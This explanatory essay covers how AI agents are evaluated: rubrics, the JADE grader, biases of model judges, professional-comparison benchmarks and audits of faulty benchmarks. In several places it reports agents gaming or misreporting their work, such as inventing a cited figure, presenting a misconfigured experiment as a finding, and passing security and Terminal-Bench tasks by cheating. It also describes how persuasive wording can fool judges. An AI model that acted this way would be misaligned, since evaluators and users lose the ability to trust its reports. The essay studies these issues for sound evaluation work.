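Suppose a town library asks an agent to report on whether it should open on Sundays. An invented rubric for this task has four criteria that earn points and one fault that loses them. The score is

S = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ⁺,

where wᵢ is the weight of item i, and sᵢ is 1 if the judge finds that item in the report and 0 otherwise. The sum below the line includes only the positive weights, which add up to 20. A judge marks three reports as follows:

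| Item | Weight | Report A | Report B | Report C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a recommendation and gives reasons | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Estimates the yearly cost from a cited source | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Uses the library's visitor figures | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Considers the effect on staff | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Contains an invented figure | −10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Score** | | **80%** | **80%** | **80%** |

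Report A recommends opening and report B recommends staying closed. B would have failed if graded against a reference answer of "open", but the rubric gives both reports the same credit for a reasoned recommendation.

Report C doesn't deserve its 80%. The agent made up the cost and linked it to the town's budget, which contains no such figure. The judge saw a number with a source and gave full credit for the cost. A judge who opened the link would have withheld those 6 points and deducted 10 more for making it up, leaving a score of 0.

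The weights matter as much as the criteria. If the library's director thought staff mattered more than visitor figures and changed the weights to 6 for staff and 2 for visitor figures, report A would drop to 70% and report B would rise to 90%. With a pass mark of 75%, A would now fail.

Adding up points also lets strengths make up for serious gaps. A report that met every criterion except the first would score 70% without telling the library what to do. An evaluator who considers the recommendation essential can make it a condition of passing instead of giving it a weight.

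### How JADE builds its criteria

Writing a new rubric for every task is slow. For HealthBench, a medical benchmark, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria over 11 months. *JADE* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which experts write general principles once and language models turn them into criteria for each task.

They tested it on BizBench, a set of 150 requests from businesses looking for suppliers or researching markets. A typical supplier request asks for FDA-certified suppliers of steel tumblers with low shipping costs to the United States. Many different lists would be useful, and the best one changes as prices do.

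JADE grades a report in six steps:

1. Labels on the request, such as its purpose and constraints, determine which of 17 expert-written "skills" apply. Each skill contains checkpoints for one aspect of the work, such as compliance with regulations.
2. A model turns those checkpoints into yes-or-no questions about the request, with weights of 5 or 10 for good qualities and −15 for serious flaws.
3. A model reads the agent's report and writes further questions about its particular claims and reasoning.
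4. Another model searches the web to check the factual claims and gives each one a score from 0 to 1.
5. A model judge answers the other questions with 0, 0.5 or 1.
6. Any conclusion that depends on a claim that failed the check gets no credit.

The third step lets JADE assess an approach that no expert anticipated, since some of the questions come from the report itself. The final score is

S = max(S_reason, 0) × S_evid.

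S_reason is a weighted score like the library's, and S_evid is the average score of the factual claims. Because the formula multiplies the two scores, a high score on one can't make up for a low score on the other.

In one report, an agent converted a price range of 999 to 1,199 Canadian dollars into about 730 to 875 US dollars. JADE compared this with current exchange rates, found a material difference and gave no credit for the argument about price. Suppose that argument was worth 10 of 20 available points, the report met every other criterion, and nine of its ten factual claims were correct. The report would score 0.5 × 0.9 = 45%, but with the right exchange rate it would have scored 100%. Such a large penalty may suit a buyer who has to act on the price, but it is harsh if the error was a few dollars. JADE also has a threshold for how large an error must be to count, which someone has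 to set.

To test the system, Lin and colleagues had five experts assess 180 reports that six models wrote for 30 requests. They measured agreement with Pearson's correlation coefficient, r, which is 1 when two sets of scores plotted against each other form a rising straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship.

| Grader | r with the experts | Cost per report |
|---|---|---|
| Model judge without criteria | 0.667 | $0.004 to $0.013 |
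| JADE without web checks | 0.844 | $0.057 |
| Full JADE | 0.858 | $0.126 |

Slightly more than half of the improvement came from giving the judge a checklist at all. A checklist that a model wrote without the experts' principles brought r to 0.769, and adding the expert skills raised it to 0.844. The web checks more than doubled the cost but raised r by only 0.014, which could be due to chance with 180 reports. They may still be worth the money, because an invented figure can matter a great deal to a buyer even if such figures are too rare to affect the correlation much.

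A high r doesn't show that a judge passes the right reports. A judge that added 20 points to every expert score would have an r of 1 but could pass reports that the experts would reject. Lin and colleagues found that the judge without criteria scored reports substantially higher than the experts did, and that JADE was stricter.

The experts needed less than 15 person-days to prepare the 17 skills, but how much time this saves depends on the field. For HealthBench, Lin and colleagues had a model summarise the physicians' criteria into general principles, then tested whether JADE ranked answers as the original criteria did. Across 474 tasks, the rank correlation was only 0.228. It rose to 0.530 after they removed about a fifth of the tasks, which involved highly specific clinical details such as exact drug doses. General principles help a judge recognise a well-argued report, but they don't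 include those details. Patients need them, so the lower figure is the better guide to how JADE would perform in medicine.

Another weakness of BizBench for evaluating conversational agents is that its requests leave out a lot of detail and most tasks consist of a single message. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the scores sensitive to an agent's style, since some agents write a detailed report at once while others expect to ask questions first. An agent that asks a buyer about quantity and budget may be doing the better job, but it gives JADE less to grade.

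### What model judges get wrong

A good rubric doesn't help if the judge applies it badly. Researchers have tested judges for several kinds of error, usually by changing something that shouldn't affect the score.

Length bias is the easiest to test. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a list, had a model reword each list, and added the reworded version above the original, which made the answers longer without adding information. GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 8.7% of the time. Better judges are harder to fool with simple repetition, but length can also affect scores in subtler ways. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), Dubois and colleagues found that one model's win rate on AlpacaEval was 22.9% when it was told to be concise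 and 64.3% when it was told to be wordy.

Evaluators can't ignore length, because a longer report may contain more. Lin and colleagues publish a second score, which divides the original score by the logarithm of the report's length. On this measure, Gemini Deep Research fell from first place on BizBench to behind four other systems, all of which wrote shorter reports. But doubling a report from 3,000 to 6,000 tokens (words or parts of words) increases the divisor by only about 9%, so an agent still gains from writing twice as much if that raises its original score by 10%.

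Judges may also prefer their own work. To detect this, researchers need to know how good the work is, because a strong model that ranks itself first may be right. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than people did, and the early Claude model gave its own about 25% higher, but they considered their data too limited to establish a bias. More recently, in Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that models preferred their own output to better work by people.

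Persuasive wording can also raise a score. In *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025), Hwang, Lee and colleagues added phrases based on seven persuasion techniques, including flattery and appeals to authority, to incorrect solutions to maths problems. The phrases left the mathematics unchanged but raised the judges' scores by up to 8% on average, and larger models were not much more resistant. If developers keep choosing the version of an agent that a judge scores highest, they may select for a confident tone along with good work, even if the agent has no intent to persuade.

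Missed flaws are harder to study, because someone has to know where the flaws are. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) solves this by planting them. A model writes two conversations based on the same documents about machine learning, biomedicine or finance. One conversation has a flaw in a single turn, such as a contradiction of an earlier answer, an unnecessary refusal or a failure to follow an earlier instruction. The judge gets credit only if it correctly identifies the better conversation, the turn with the flaw and the type of flaw. With seven types of flaw and five turns, a judge that guessed at random would have a 1 in 70 chance of success.

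Both conversations put the assistant in the same difficult situation. If the flaw is an invented answer, for example, the user in each conversation asks something the documents don't cover. One assistant makes up an answer and the other admits it doesn't know. Because both conversations contain such a question, the judge can't identify the worse one from the question alone.

Tang and colleagues rated 21 judges on a scale like the one used for chess players, and the best and worst were nearly 1,200 points apart. On the usual chess scale, the best judge would get more than 99% of pairs right at a difficulty where the worst got half. Weaker judges tended to name the same type of flaw whatever was actually wrong. Rewriting the instructions for a mid-ranked judge did not make it competitive with the best judges at its price. Several models with downloadable weights outranked leading commercial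 ones, so an evaluator can't rely on the maker's reputation to choose a judge.

This test also has a reference, the flaw that the generator was told to plant. Tang and colleagues had another model check every pair, but a human audit still found wrong labels concentrated among the pairs that judges most often failed, so they removed the most difficult pairs. Some of the judges' apparent errors on those pairs must have been correct answers. Faulty answer keys in τ-bench similarly caused agents that followed the policy to fail.

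### A professional's work as the standard

A judge who knows the field compares an agent's result with a person's and decides which is better. The person's result sets the threshold, so no one has to list everything that makes the work good.

OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) applies this method to 44 occupations from the nine largest sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief, a nursing care plan or an engineering drawing, and produced a result for each. Other professionals from the same occupation then compared that result with an agent's, without knowing which was which, and recorded a win, tie or loss for the agent. In the original study, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying 47.6% of the comparisons.

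A score of 50% on this measure doesn't mean that the agent equals the professional. If the two were equally good and the graders called a share T of the comparisons ties, the agent would win or tie

T + (1 − T)/2 = (1 + T)/2

of the time. With 10% ties, equality would mean a score of 55%. The figure also says little about how bad the losses were. A slightly untidy spreadsheet and a dangerous care plan each count as one loss.

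By OpenAI's measure, two human experts agreed about 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with the experts almost as often, about 66% of the time. Such modest agreement is tolerable for an average over hundreds of comparisons, but not for deciding whether an agent did one particular job well.

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests agents on 240 projects that clients had already paid freelancers to complete. The projects come from 23 areas of work, including architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. The agent gets the client's brief and files and must deliver the finished product. People compare it with the freelancer's product and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that the agent passes.

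The best agent in the original study passed 2.5% of the projects (6 of 240). Of the failures, 45.6% involved work below a professional standard and 35.7% involved incomplete or malformed files. Thirteen months later, in November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported that the leading agent, Claude Fable 5.2, passed 41.3%, or about 99 projects, while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each passed about 21%.

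Mazeika and colleagues report that the evaluators agreed on 94.4% of their decisions in the original study. That sounds far better than GDPval's 71%, but agreement is easy when nearly every project fails. Two evaluators who each rejected 97% of projects at random would agree on

0.97² + 0.03² ≈ 94%

of them. The figure therefore shows little about how evaluators handle close calls, which were rare when agents delivered corrupted files. They will be more common for an agent that passes 41.3% of the time, so the agreement needs measuring again.

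GDPval and the Remote Labor Index appeared within weeks of each other and both judged whether AI work was as good as a professional's, yet the best score was 47.6% on GDPval and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. The main reason is probably that the work differs. GDPval tasks involve producing documents and similar files, and take a professional about seven hours. Remote Labor Index projects took freelancers nearly 29 hours on average and often involve video, sound or three-dimensional models. A claim that an AI matches professionals therefore means little unless the reader knows which jobs the evaluators chose.

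Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that benchmarks like GDPval are wrong to select fields by their share of the economy, because AI's effects are unevenly distributed and many tasks don't justify the price of the most capable models. Their benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, cybersecurity and finance, and deliberately leaves out government and real estate. This makes sense for tracking the most capable models where they are likely to matter most, but a local council deciding whether to buy an agent would learn more from the fields GDPx leaves out.

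### Work that an employer would accept

In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its daily work and tested them against the standard it applies to its own staff. The tasks included designing graphics and interactive data tools, writing short research reports, and planning experiments. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, each model received about as much background as a new employee would, and its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt per task and no human help.

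In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65% of rubric items met. Every task still counted as a failure, because only a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could leave the task to the model. The models may have met the easier items. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into useful experiments.

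Completing two thirds of the rubric items may be worth much less than two thirds of the job, as one of GPT-6 Astra's mistakes shows. In a pilot experiment, it set the output limit for other models too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a major finding about what the models could do. It could still earn rubric points for running the experiment, analysing the data and writing a clear report, but its conclusion would be wrong, and someone at Epoch would have to catch the error.

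Hong repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% when graded by hand. Again, none of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

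Fable and Astra roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results but differ by 17 points when graded on real work. This difference is weaker evidence if the number of tasks is small. With 11 tasks, as in October, each one contributes about nine points to the average, so a couple of unusually good or bad attempts could account for the gap.

The finding that no task met the standard also depends on which tasks Epoch keeps. Before publishing the October results, Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that work. If evaluators drop each task once a model can do it, the remaining tasks will always make automation look further away than it is. Hong and colleagues disclose the removal, and anyone who quotes the result should too.

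METR found a similar difference between work that a program can check and work that takes judgement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimisation, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

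METR also included tasks without a clear answer. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports, citing MIT Technology Review, that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This result is also a reason for caution about model judges, since scoring an argument is much like grading a report.

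Models are improving at these tasks as well. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year ago were "clearly below the bar". But METR can't calculate a doubling time for this progress because it has no scale for how useful an evaluation is. Matt Putz, one of its researchers, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. The hours a person would need are also a poor measure of difficulty here, because someone can spend a week designing an evaluation that nobody wants.

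### The price of accepting more answers

All these methods can accept good work that a fixed reference would reject, as METR's maintainers could when they reviewed code instead of running tests. However, JADE costs 13 cents per report, at least ten times the price of a plain model judge, though developers can still afford to grade thousands of reports. Comparing animations with a freelancer's requires a person to review every attempt.

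The results are also harder to repeat. Comparing the same two databases gives the same verdict every time. JADE's scores varied only slightly when Lin and colleagues ran it three times, but its web checks depend on what is online that day. A report that quotes today's exchange rate correctly may fail the same check next month. Human graders change jobs, and companies withdraw models used as judges. If evaluators save the judge's questions, answers and sources, others can see why a report got its score, but they may not be able to reproduce it.

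A rubric doesn't settle disagreements about the right answer either. For the airline tasks in τ²-bench, a rubric could give 10 points to Claude Opus 4.5 for getting a bereaved customer onto the right flight and deduct 15 for defeating the purpose of the fare rule. The agent would fail with those weights and pass if the evaluator swapped them. Anyone who thought the original answer key was unfair to the agent would object to the deduction, and an airline that agreed with the key would want to keep the deduction.

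## Can fixed benchmarks be repaired, and what are they still good for?

Judges and rubrics cost more and are harder to repeat, so many evaluators would rather repair fixed benchmarks than abandon them. They have tried auditing the tasks, hiding or renewing them, replacing pass/fail with a graded score, and writing tasks specifically for benchmarks.

### The case for a fixed reference

Fixed benchmarks are cheap to run at scale. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 agent runs with nine models on nine benchmarks, covering coding, websites, science and customer service, for about $40,000 in total, or less than $2 per run. After a run, a program can grade the result by comparing two databases, which costs almost nothing.

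Anyone can also repeat a fixed benchmark's comparison and inspect its reference answers. Without a written answer key to check, researchers could not have shown that 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks were faulty. A hired expert may not be able to explain each judgement, so a systematic error is harder to find.

For a closed task, the end state is enough to determine whether the agent succeeded. If a customer is owed a refund to the original card, the shop's records show whether the agent made it. A good check also covers side effects. AutomationBench, for instance, inspects simulated business software for changes the agent should have made and changes it should not have made. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of agents for office work, describes such checks as clear and repeatable, but able to establish only whether the requirements they cover were met.

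A test that stays the same also allows comparison over time, but developers often don't use it that way. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) examines the reports that seven companies published with 57 of their leading models. In a typical report, only a third of the agent results used the same benchmark, version, tasks and harness that the company had used for its previous leading model.

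Even a faulty benchmark can rank agents fairly well. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, audited Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, and found defects in 28 of them. Repairing these raised agents' scores by up to 12 percentage points but hardly changed the order of the 19 agents they tested. They measured this with Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

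where n is the number of agents and d is the number of places each one moved. It is 1 if nobody moves, and here it was 0.958. With 19 agents and no ties, Σd² is then about 48, so a typical agent moved between one and two places.

The faulty version was therefore reliable enough for choosing between a strong agent and a weak one, but not for choosing between two agents ranked next to each other or for measuring what share of the tasks an agent could do. The longer November version of *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) draws the same distinction. Rankings on other benchmarks aren't always stable. Stricter tests moved the leading agent on SWE-bench Verified from first place to fifth.

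### Auditing the tasks

Zhu and colleagues applied their checklist to CVE-Bench, in which agents attack web applications. One type of attack extracts information from a database that never displays it. The attacker sends a query that makes the database pause if, say, a password begins with "a", and then times the reply. CVE-Bench counted this attack as successful if the pause command appeared in the database's log. But a command can appear in the log without running, so an agent could pass by putting it anywhere in a query. This fault raised measured performance by 32.5 percentage points.

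Another type of attack makes the application contact a forbidden server. The grader checked only whether something had contacted that server, so agents, which were on the same network, could pass by contacting it directly. Zhu and colleagues became suspicious when agents kept passing in trial runs. After they blocked the direct route, success rates fell by 10%. Cybersecurity experts confirmed that the checklist had reduced the overestimate by about 33 points. The repair was possible because an attack either works or doesn't, so experts could define success precisely and write a better check.

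*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) uses a coding agent to check benchmark tasks, because checking tens of thousands by hand would take far too long. The system, Auto Benchmark Audit, first collects each task's instructions, environment and tests. The agent, which uses Claude Opus 4.7, then looks for requirements missing from the instructions, resources missing from the environment, and graders that reject good work or accept bad work. It labels a fault major if it makes the task unsolvable, and minor if someone with enough expertise could work around it.

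The audit covered 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It found major faults in 25.7% of the tasks and only minor ones in another 15.1%. Major faults affected 13.2% of mathematics tasks, 14.1% of coding tasks and 20.6% of agent and tool-use tasks, but more than 40% of tasks in medicine and in AI safety.

The most independent test of the audit came from Terminal-Bench 2.0, whose maintainers had prepared repairs without seeing the audit's findings. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues counted 21 separate faults that those repairs addressed. A version of the audit that also read records of agents' runs had found 14 exactly and another 3 in part. The researchers also reviewed 56 major findings from the main audit by hand, and judged 73% completely correct and 91% at least partly correct.

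The 25.7% therefore includes some false alarms and leaves out some real faults. If 73% of the flagged tasks were faulty, the figure would drop to about 19%, before adding the faults that the audit missed. Removing the flagged tasks raised average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Removing tasks that were merely difficult would also raise scores, so the increase doesn't prove that the flagged tasks were unfair.

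Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* that human reviewers miss so many faults because people who write a task tend to assume that their own choices are obvious. One task in ScienceAgentBench, a set of scientific data-analysis problems, asks for a list of drugs in a chemical notation called SMILES, but its grader searches for the drugs' names, so an agent that followed the instructions would fail. This task had passed several rounds of human review.

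BenchGuard, a system built by Tu and colleagues, has a language model read a task's instructions, reference solution, grading script and environment together to look for faults. ScienceAgentBench's developers confirmed 12 faults that it found. Tu and colleagues also tested it on 50 bioinformatics tasks in which independent experts had corrected 24 faults. Five models together found 20 of these for under $15, while the best single model found 13. The five models produced 383 findings, many of them duplicates, so a person still has to decide which are real. Sorting the findings that matched none of the experts' corrections took less than an hour.

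*AgentSuite* (Suh, Ji and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach with component-based benchmark auditing (COBA), which divides a task into the user's request, the tools and environment, the expected answer or actions, and the scoring rules. COBA uses fixed rules and a language model to look for mismatches between these parts, such as an answer key that requires cancelling a flight when the airline's policy forbids it. *AgentSuite* reports close agreement between COBA's findings and those of expert reviewers on widely used agent benchmarks.

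Auditors can also use models' scores to find flawed questions. Sanmi Koyejo and Sang Truong at Stanford University looked for questions that unusually many models got wrong, then had a language model assess each one before a person reviewed it. According to Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025), 84% of the questions flagged across nine benchmarks had demonstrable flaws. This method is good at finding faults that models have already run into, but not faults that will only affect a more resourceful agent.

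Once an audit has found a faulty task, the benchmark's makers can delete it or fix it. Princeton's cleaned version of the τ-bench airline section deletes the 24 faulty tasks, which leaves a much smaller test. For an agent with an 80% success rate, the standard error of a score from one attempt per task rises from

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) ≈ 5.7 points to √(0.8 × 0.2 / 26) ≈ 7.8 points.

Terminal-Bench (2026) instead fixed its 28 defective tasks and released the result as version 2.1, which still has 89 tasks. Twelve of the defects appeared only after the original release, as software that the tasks depended on changed, so a benchmark that passes one audit may fail a later one.

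### Secrecy and renewal

An audit can't remove a published solution from a model's training data. Benchmark makers can reduce the risk of solutions ending up there by keeping tasks private, so outsiders see only the score. SWE-Bench Pro, for example, holds back more than half its tasks. Makers can also keep adding tasks that are newer than the models' training data, as LiveBench and LiveCodeBench do.

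Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied whether such measures delay saturation, the point at which a benchmark can no longer separate the leading models. They calculated an index for 60 text-based benchmarks:

S = exp(−R²), with R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE.

Here s₁ and s₅ are the scores of the best and fifth-best models, and SE is the estimated random error in the difference between them. S is close to 1 when the difference is small compared with the error. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the best model scored 99.2% and the fifth 98.2%. The estimated error was 3.4 points, so R was about 0.30 and S about 0.92. Akhtar and colleagues called a benchmark highly saturated if S was at least 0.7, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks met that threshold.

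That total depends on how they estimated the error. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating the results, they treated a test with n questions as though it had only √n, so MATH-500 counted as about 22 questions. When they used the full number, the benchmarks kept roughly the same order, but only 18.3% stayed in the same saturation band, out of five. Comparisons between benchmarks are therefore more reliable than the claim that nearly half are saturated.

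Akhtar and colleagues found that private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones, and concluded that secrecy alone doesn't keep a benchmark useful. But they compared only 4 private benchmarks with 56 public ones, so the study could easily have missed a real difference.

The result is even weaker evidence about contamination, because the index measures how closely the models' scores bunch together. If five models all learned to solve a private test without any leak, their scores would bunch together and S would be close to 1. If one model had memorised the answers to a public test and the others hadn't, the gap between them would grow and S would fall. Private tasks may therefore keep solutions out of training data, as intended, and still stop separating the best models.

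Akhtar and colleagues found that age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation when they considered all the factors together. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, although this trend was not statistically significant by itself. Larger benchmarks were less saturated. Saturation can be good news if a valid test has stopped separating models because they have all mastered the task.

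Regularly renewing a benchmark's questions didn't guarantee that it would separate the leading models either. LiveBench had an S of 0.99, even though the best models scored only about 79%. New questions make memorisation less likely, but they can't separate models that are about equally good.

Renewal also makes old scores harder to compare with new ones. Terminal-Bench's tasks are now updated continually. Version 4.0 dropped every task that all the latest models solved five times out of five and fixed 19 others. When a change affects the agent's environment or the set of tasks, the first part of the version number goes up, so users know to rerun their agents before comparing scores. Rerunning a few agents may be enough to link two versions. Dong and colleagues split ALE-Bench, a set of programming contests, into an older half and a harder new half. By running only three agents on both halves,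 they could place scores on a common scale almost as accurately as if they had rerun every old model, with a difference of 1 to 3 points.

Keeping tasks secret or writing new ones doesn't change what the grader accepts. If the pyreverse task had been secret, or written last week, its tests would still have failed an agent that didn't name its function "get_annotation".

### Scores that go beyond the reference

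Scores may also bunch together because the grader discards information. Dong and colleagues re-scored released runs from eight benchmarks and found two ways that pass/fail grading does this.

Pass-or-fail scoring is too coarse to separate similar agents. The top ten agents on SWE-bench Verified were within 3.6 points of each other, and adjacent agents were at most 1.4 points apart. With 500 tasks, Dong and colleagues' statistical test could reliably detect only differences of about 6.3 points. The benchmark's tests also contained errors, and when Dong and colleagues corrected the scores using Yu and colleagues' stricter tests, 8 of 18 adjacent pairs among the top 30 agents changed places. Deleting the same share of passes at random reversed about as many pairs, so the order of adjacent agents was mostly noise.

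The other fault is that an answer better than the reference scores no higher than one that matches it. ALE-Bench gives each contest entry a numerical score, and those scores separate the top ten models into three distinct groups. Dong and colleagues regraded the same runs pass/fail, with the median human contestant as the pass mark. Five models passed 39 of the 40 contests, and the top ten became indistinguishable, although nearly half of all runs had beaten the median contestant.

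Raising the pass mark so that an agent had to match the contest winner let the test separate newer models again, but it could not separate the 89% of models released by the end of 2025 that scored zero on every contest.

Dong and colleagues propose a graded score instead. For a measured quantity J where more is better, such as the speed-up of a program, the score for a task is

s = G × min(3, max(0, log(J / J_base) / log(J_ref / J_base))).

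G is 1 if the work passes a strict correctness check and 0 otherwise. J_base is a simple baseline, and J_ref is the level of a strong human or expert solution. The score is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the reference, and is capped at 3.

Suppose a program takes 80 seconds and an expert's version takes 20. The baseline speed-up is 1 and the reference speed-up is 4. The table shows how three methods would grade different versions of the program. The linear score is (J − J_base) / (J_ref − J_base).

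| Agent's version | Speed-up | Pass/fail at the expert's speed | Linear score | Clipped log-ratio score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 seconds | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 seconds | 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 20 seconds | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 seconds | 16 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| 1 second | 80 | 1 | 26.3 | 3 |
| 1 second, wrong output | 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Pass/fail grading gives the same mark to a version that takes 20 seconds and one that takes 1 second. The linear score separates them, but a score of 26.3 on a single task could outweigh 26 tasks on which another agent matched the expert.

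The score uses a logarithm because credit for successive speedups should add up. If one change makes a program twice as fast and another makes it three times as fast, the two together make it six times as fast, so the credit for a sixfold speedup should equal the credit for a twofold speedup plus the credit for a threefold one. The only continuous functions that satisfy f(xy) = f(x) + f(y) are multiples of the logarithm. The limit of 3 is a convention that prevents a task with a poor reference from dominating the average, as could happen if an expert had made a program only 0.1% faster.

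This score separates the top ten models on ALE-Bench into three groups again. Grading beyond the reference helps less when few agents reach the reference. On MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, pass/fail grading separated the top ten into four groups, while the graded score separated them into only three.

Dong and colleagues also reran 13 Terminal-Bench tasks with four models, changing the tests only to print the quantity they measured. On one task, three of the models passed on every run, but Claude Opus 5's median speed-up was 10.9-fold, compared with 1.3-fold for the others. Two runs by another model had passed by cheating, and they stood out because their measurements were unusual.

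Most agent tasks don't have such a number. An agent asked to refund a card, for example, either refunds the right one or doesn't, so it can't do three times as well as the expert. Only 18 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 compare a quantity with a threshold, and Dong and colleagues found none in samples from SWE-bench Verified, OSWorld-Verified and τ²-bench.

### Tasks written for the purpose

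OpenAI attributes many of the faults in SWE-Bench Pro to collecting tasks from old pull requests. Developers and maintainers discuss a change at length, so the original request, the final code and the tests don't always match. OpenAI therefore wants experienced developers to write new tasks specifically for evaluating models. A developer who writes the request and the tests together can make sure that the request includes everything the tests require.

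Akhtar and colleagues' study offers some support for this, since benchmarks compiled by experts were less saturated than others of a similar age. But purpose-built tasks can be faulty too, as τ-bench's airline section shows. ScienceAgentBench still had at least 12 faults after nine subject experts helped review it.

Task writers already know their own solution, so they need someone who doesn't know it to test the task. A second developer who tried the pyreverse task from the issue alone might have exposed its fault. An automated audit can do a similar check more cheaply, and OpenAI says better models now make these audits easier.

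Writing tasks by hand also takes far more labour than collecting them, which limits their number. A few dozen carefully written tasks would contain fewer faults, but they would distinguish between similar agents less well unless each agent attempted every task many times.

### Which tasks can be repaired

These repairs are enough when people can define success without describing one particular solution. For example, a check can test whether a shop refunded the right amount, or whether a program gives the correct output in less time. If an audit finds a bad check for such a task, an expert can replace it. The repairs also work when several results are good, if someone can list them or write a condition that covers them all, as with two equally priced flights for Mia Li.

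Repairs to fixed benchmarks are not enough when a task has an unlimited number of good results. If an agent writes a good market report that the reference doesn't allow for, the benchmark's makers can add it to the accepted answers, but the next agent may write a good report that isn't among them either. The researchers who designed the repairs leave such tasks out. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues excluded benchmarks with subjective grading, and Tu and colleagues excluded open-ended conversation. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that work such as the reports and plans in GDPval has neither a clear pass condition nor a single quantity to measure.

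Fixed checks can still cover part of an open-ended task. If a customer asks for a holiday somewhere warm in March for under $600, a program can check the dates and the total price. An agent that books a $900 trip has failed, no matter how good the hotel is. If the price and dates are right, someone still has to judge whether the trip suits the customer.
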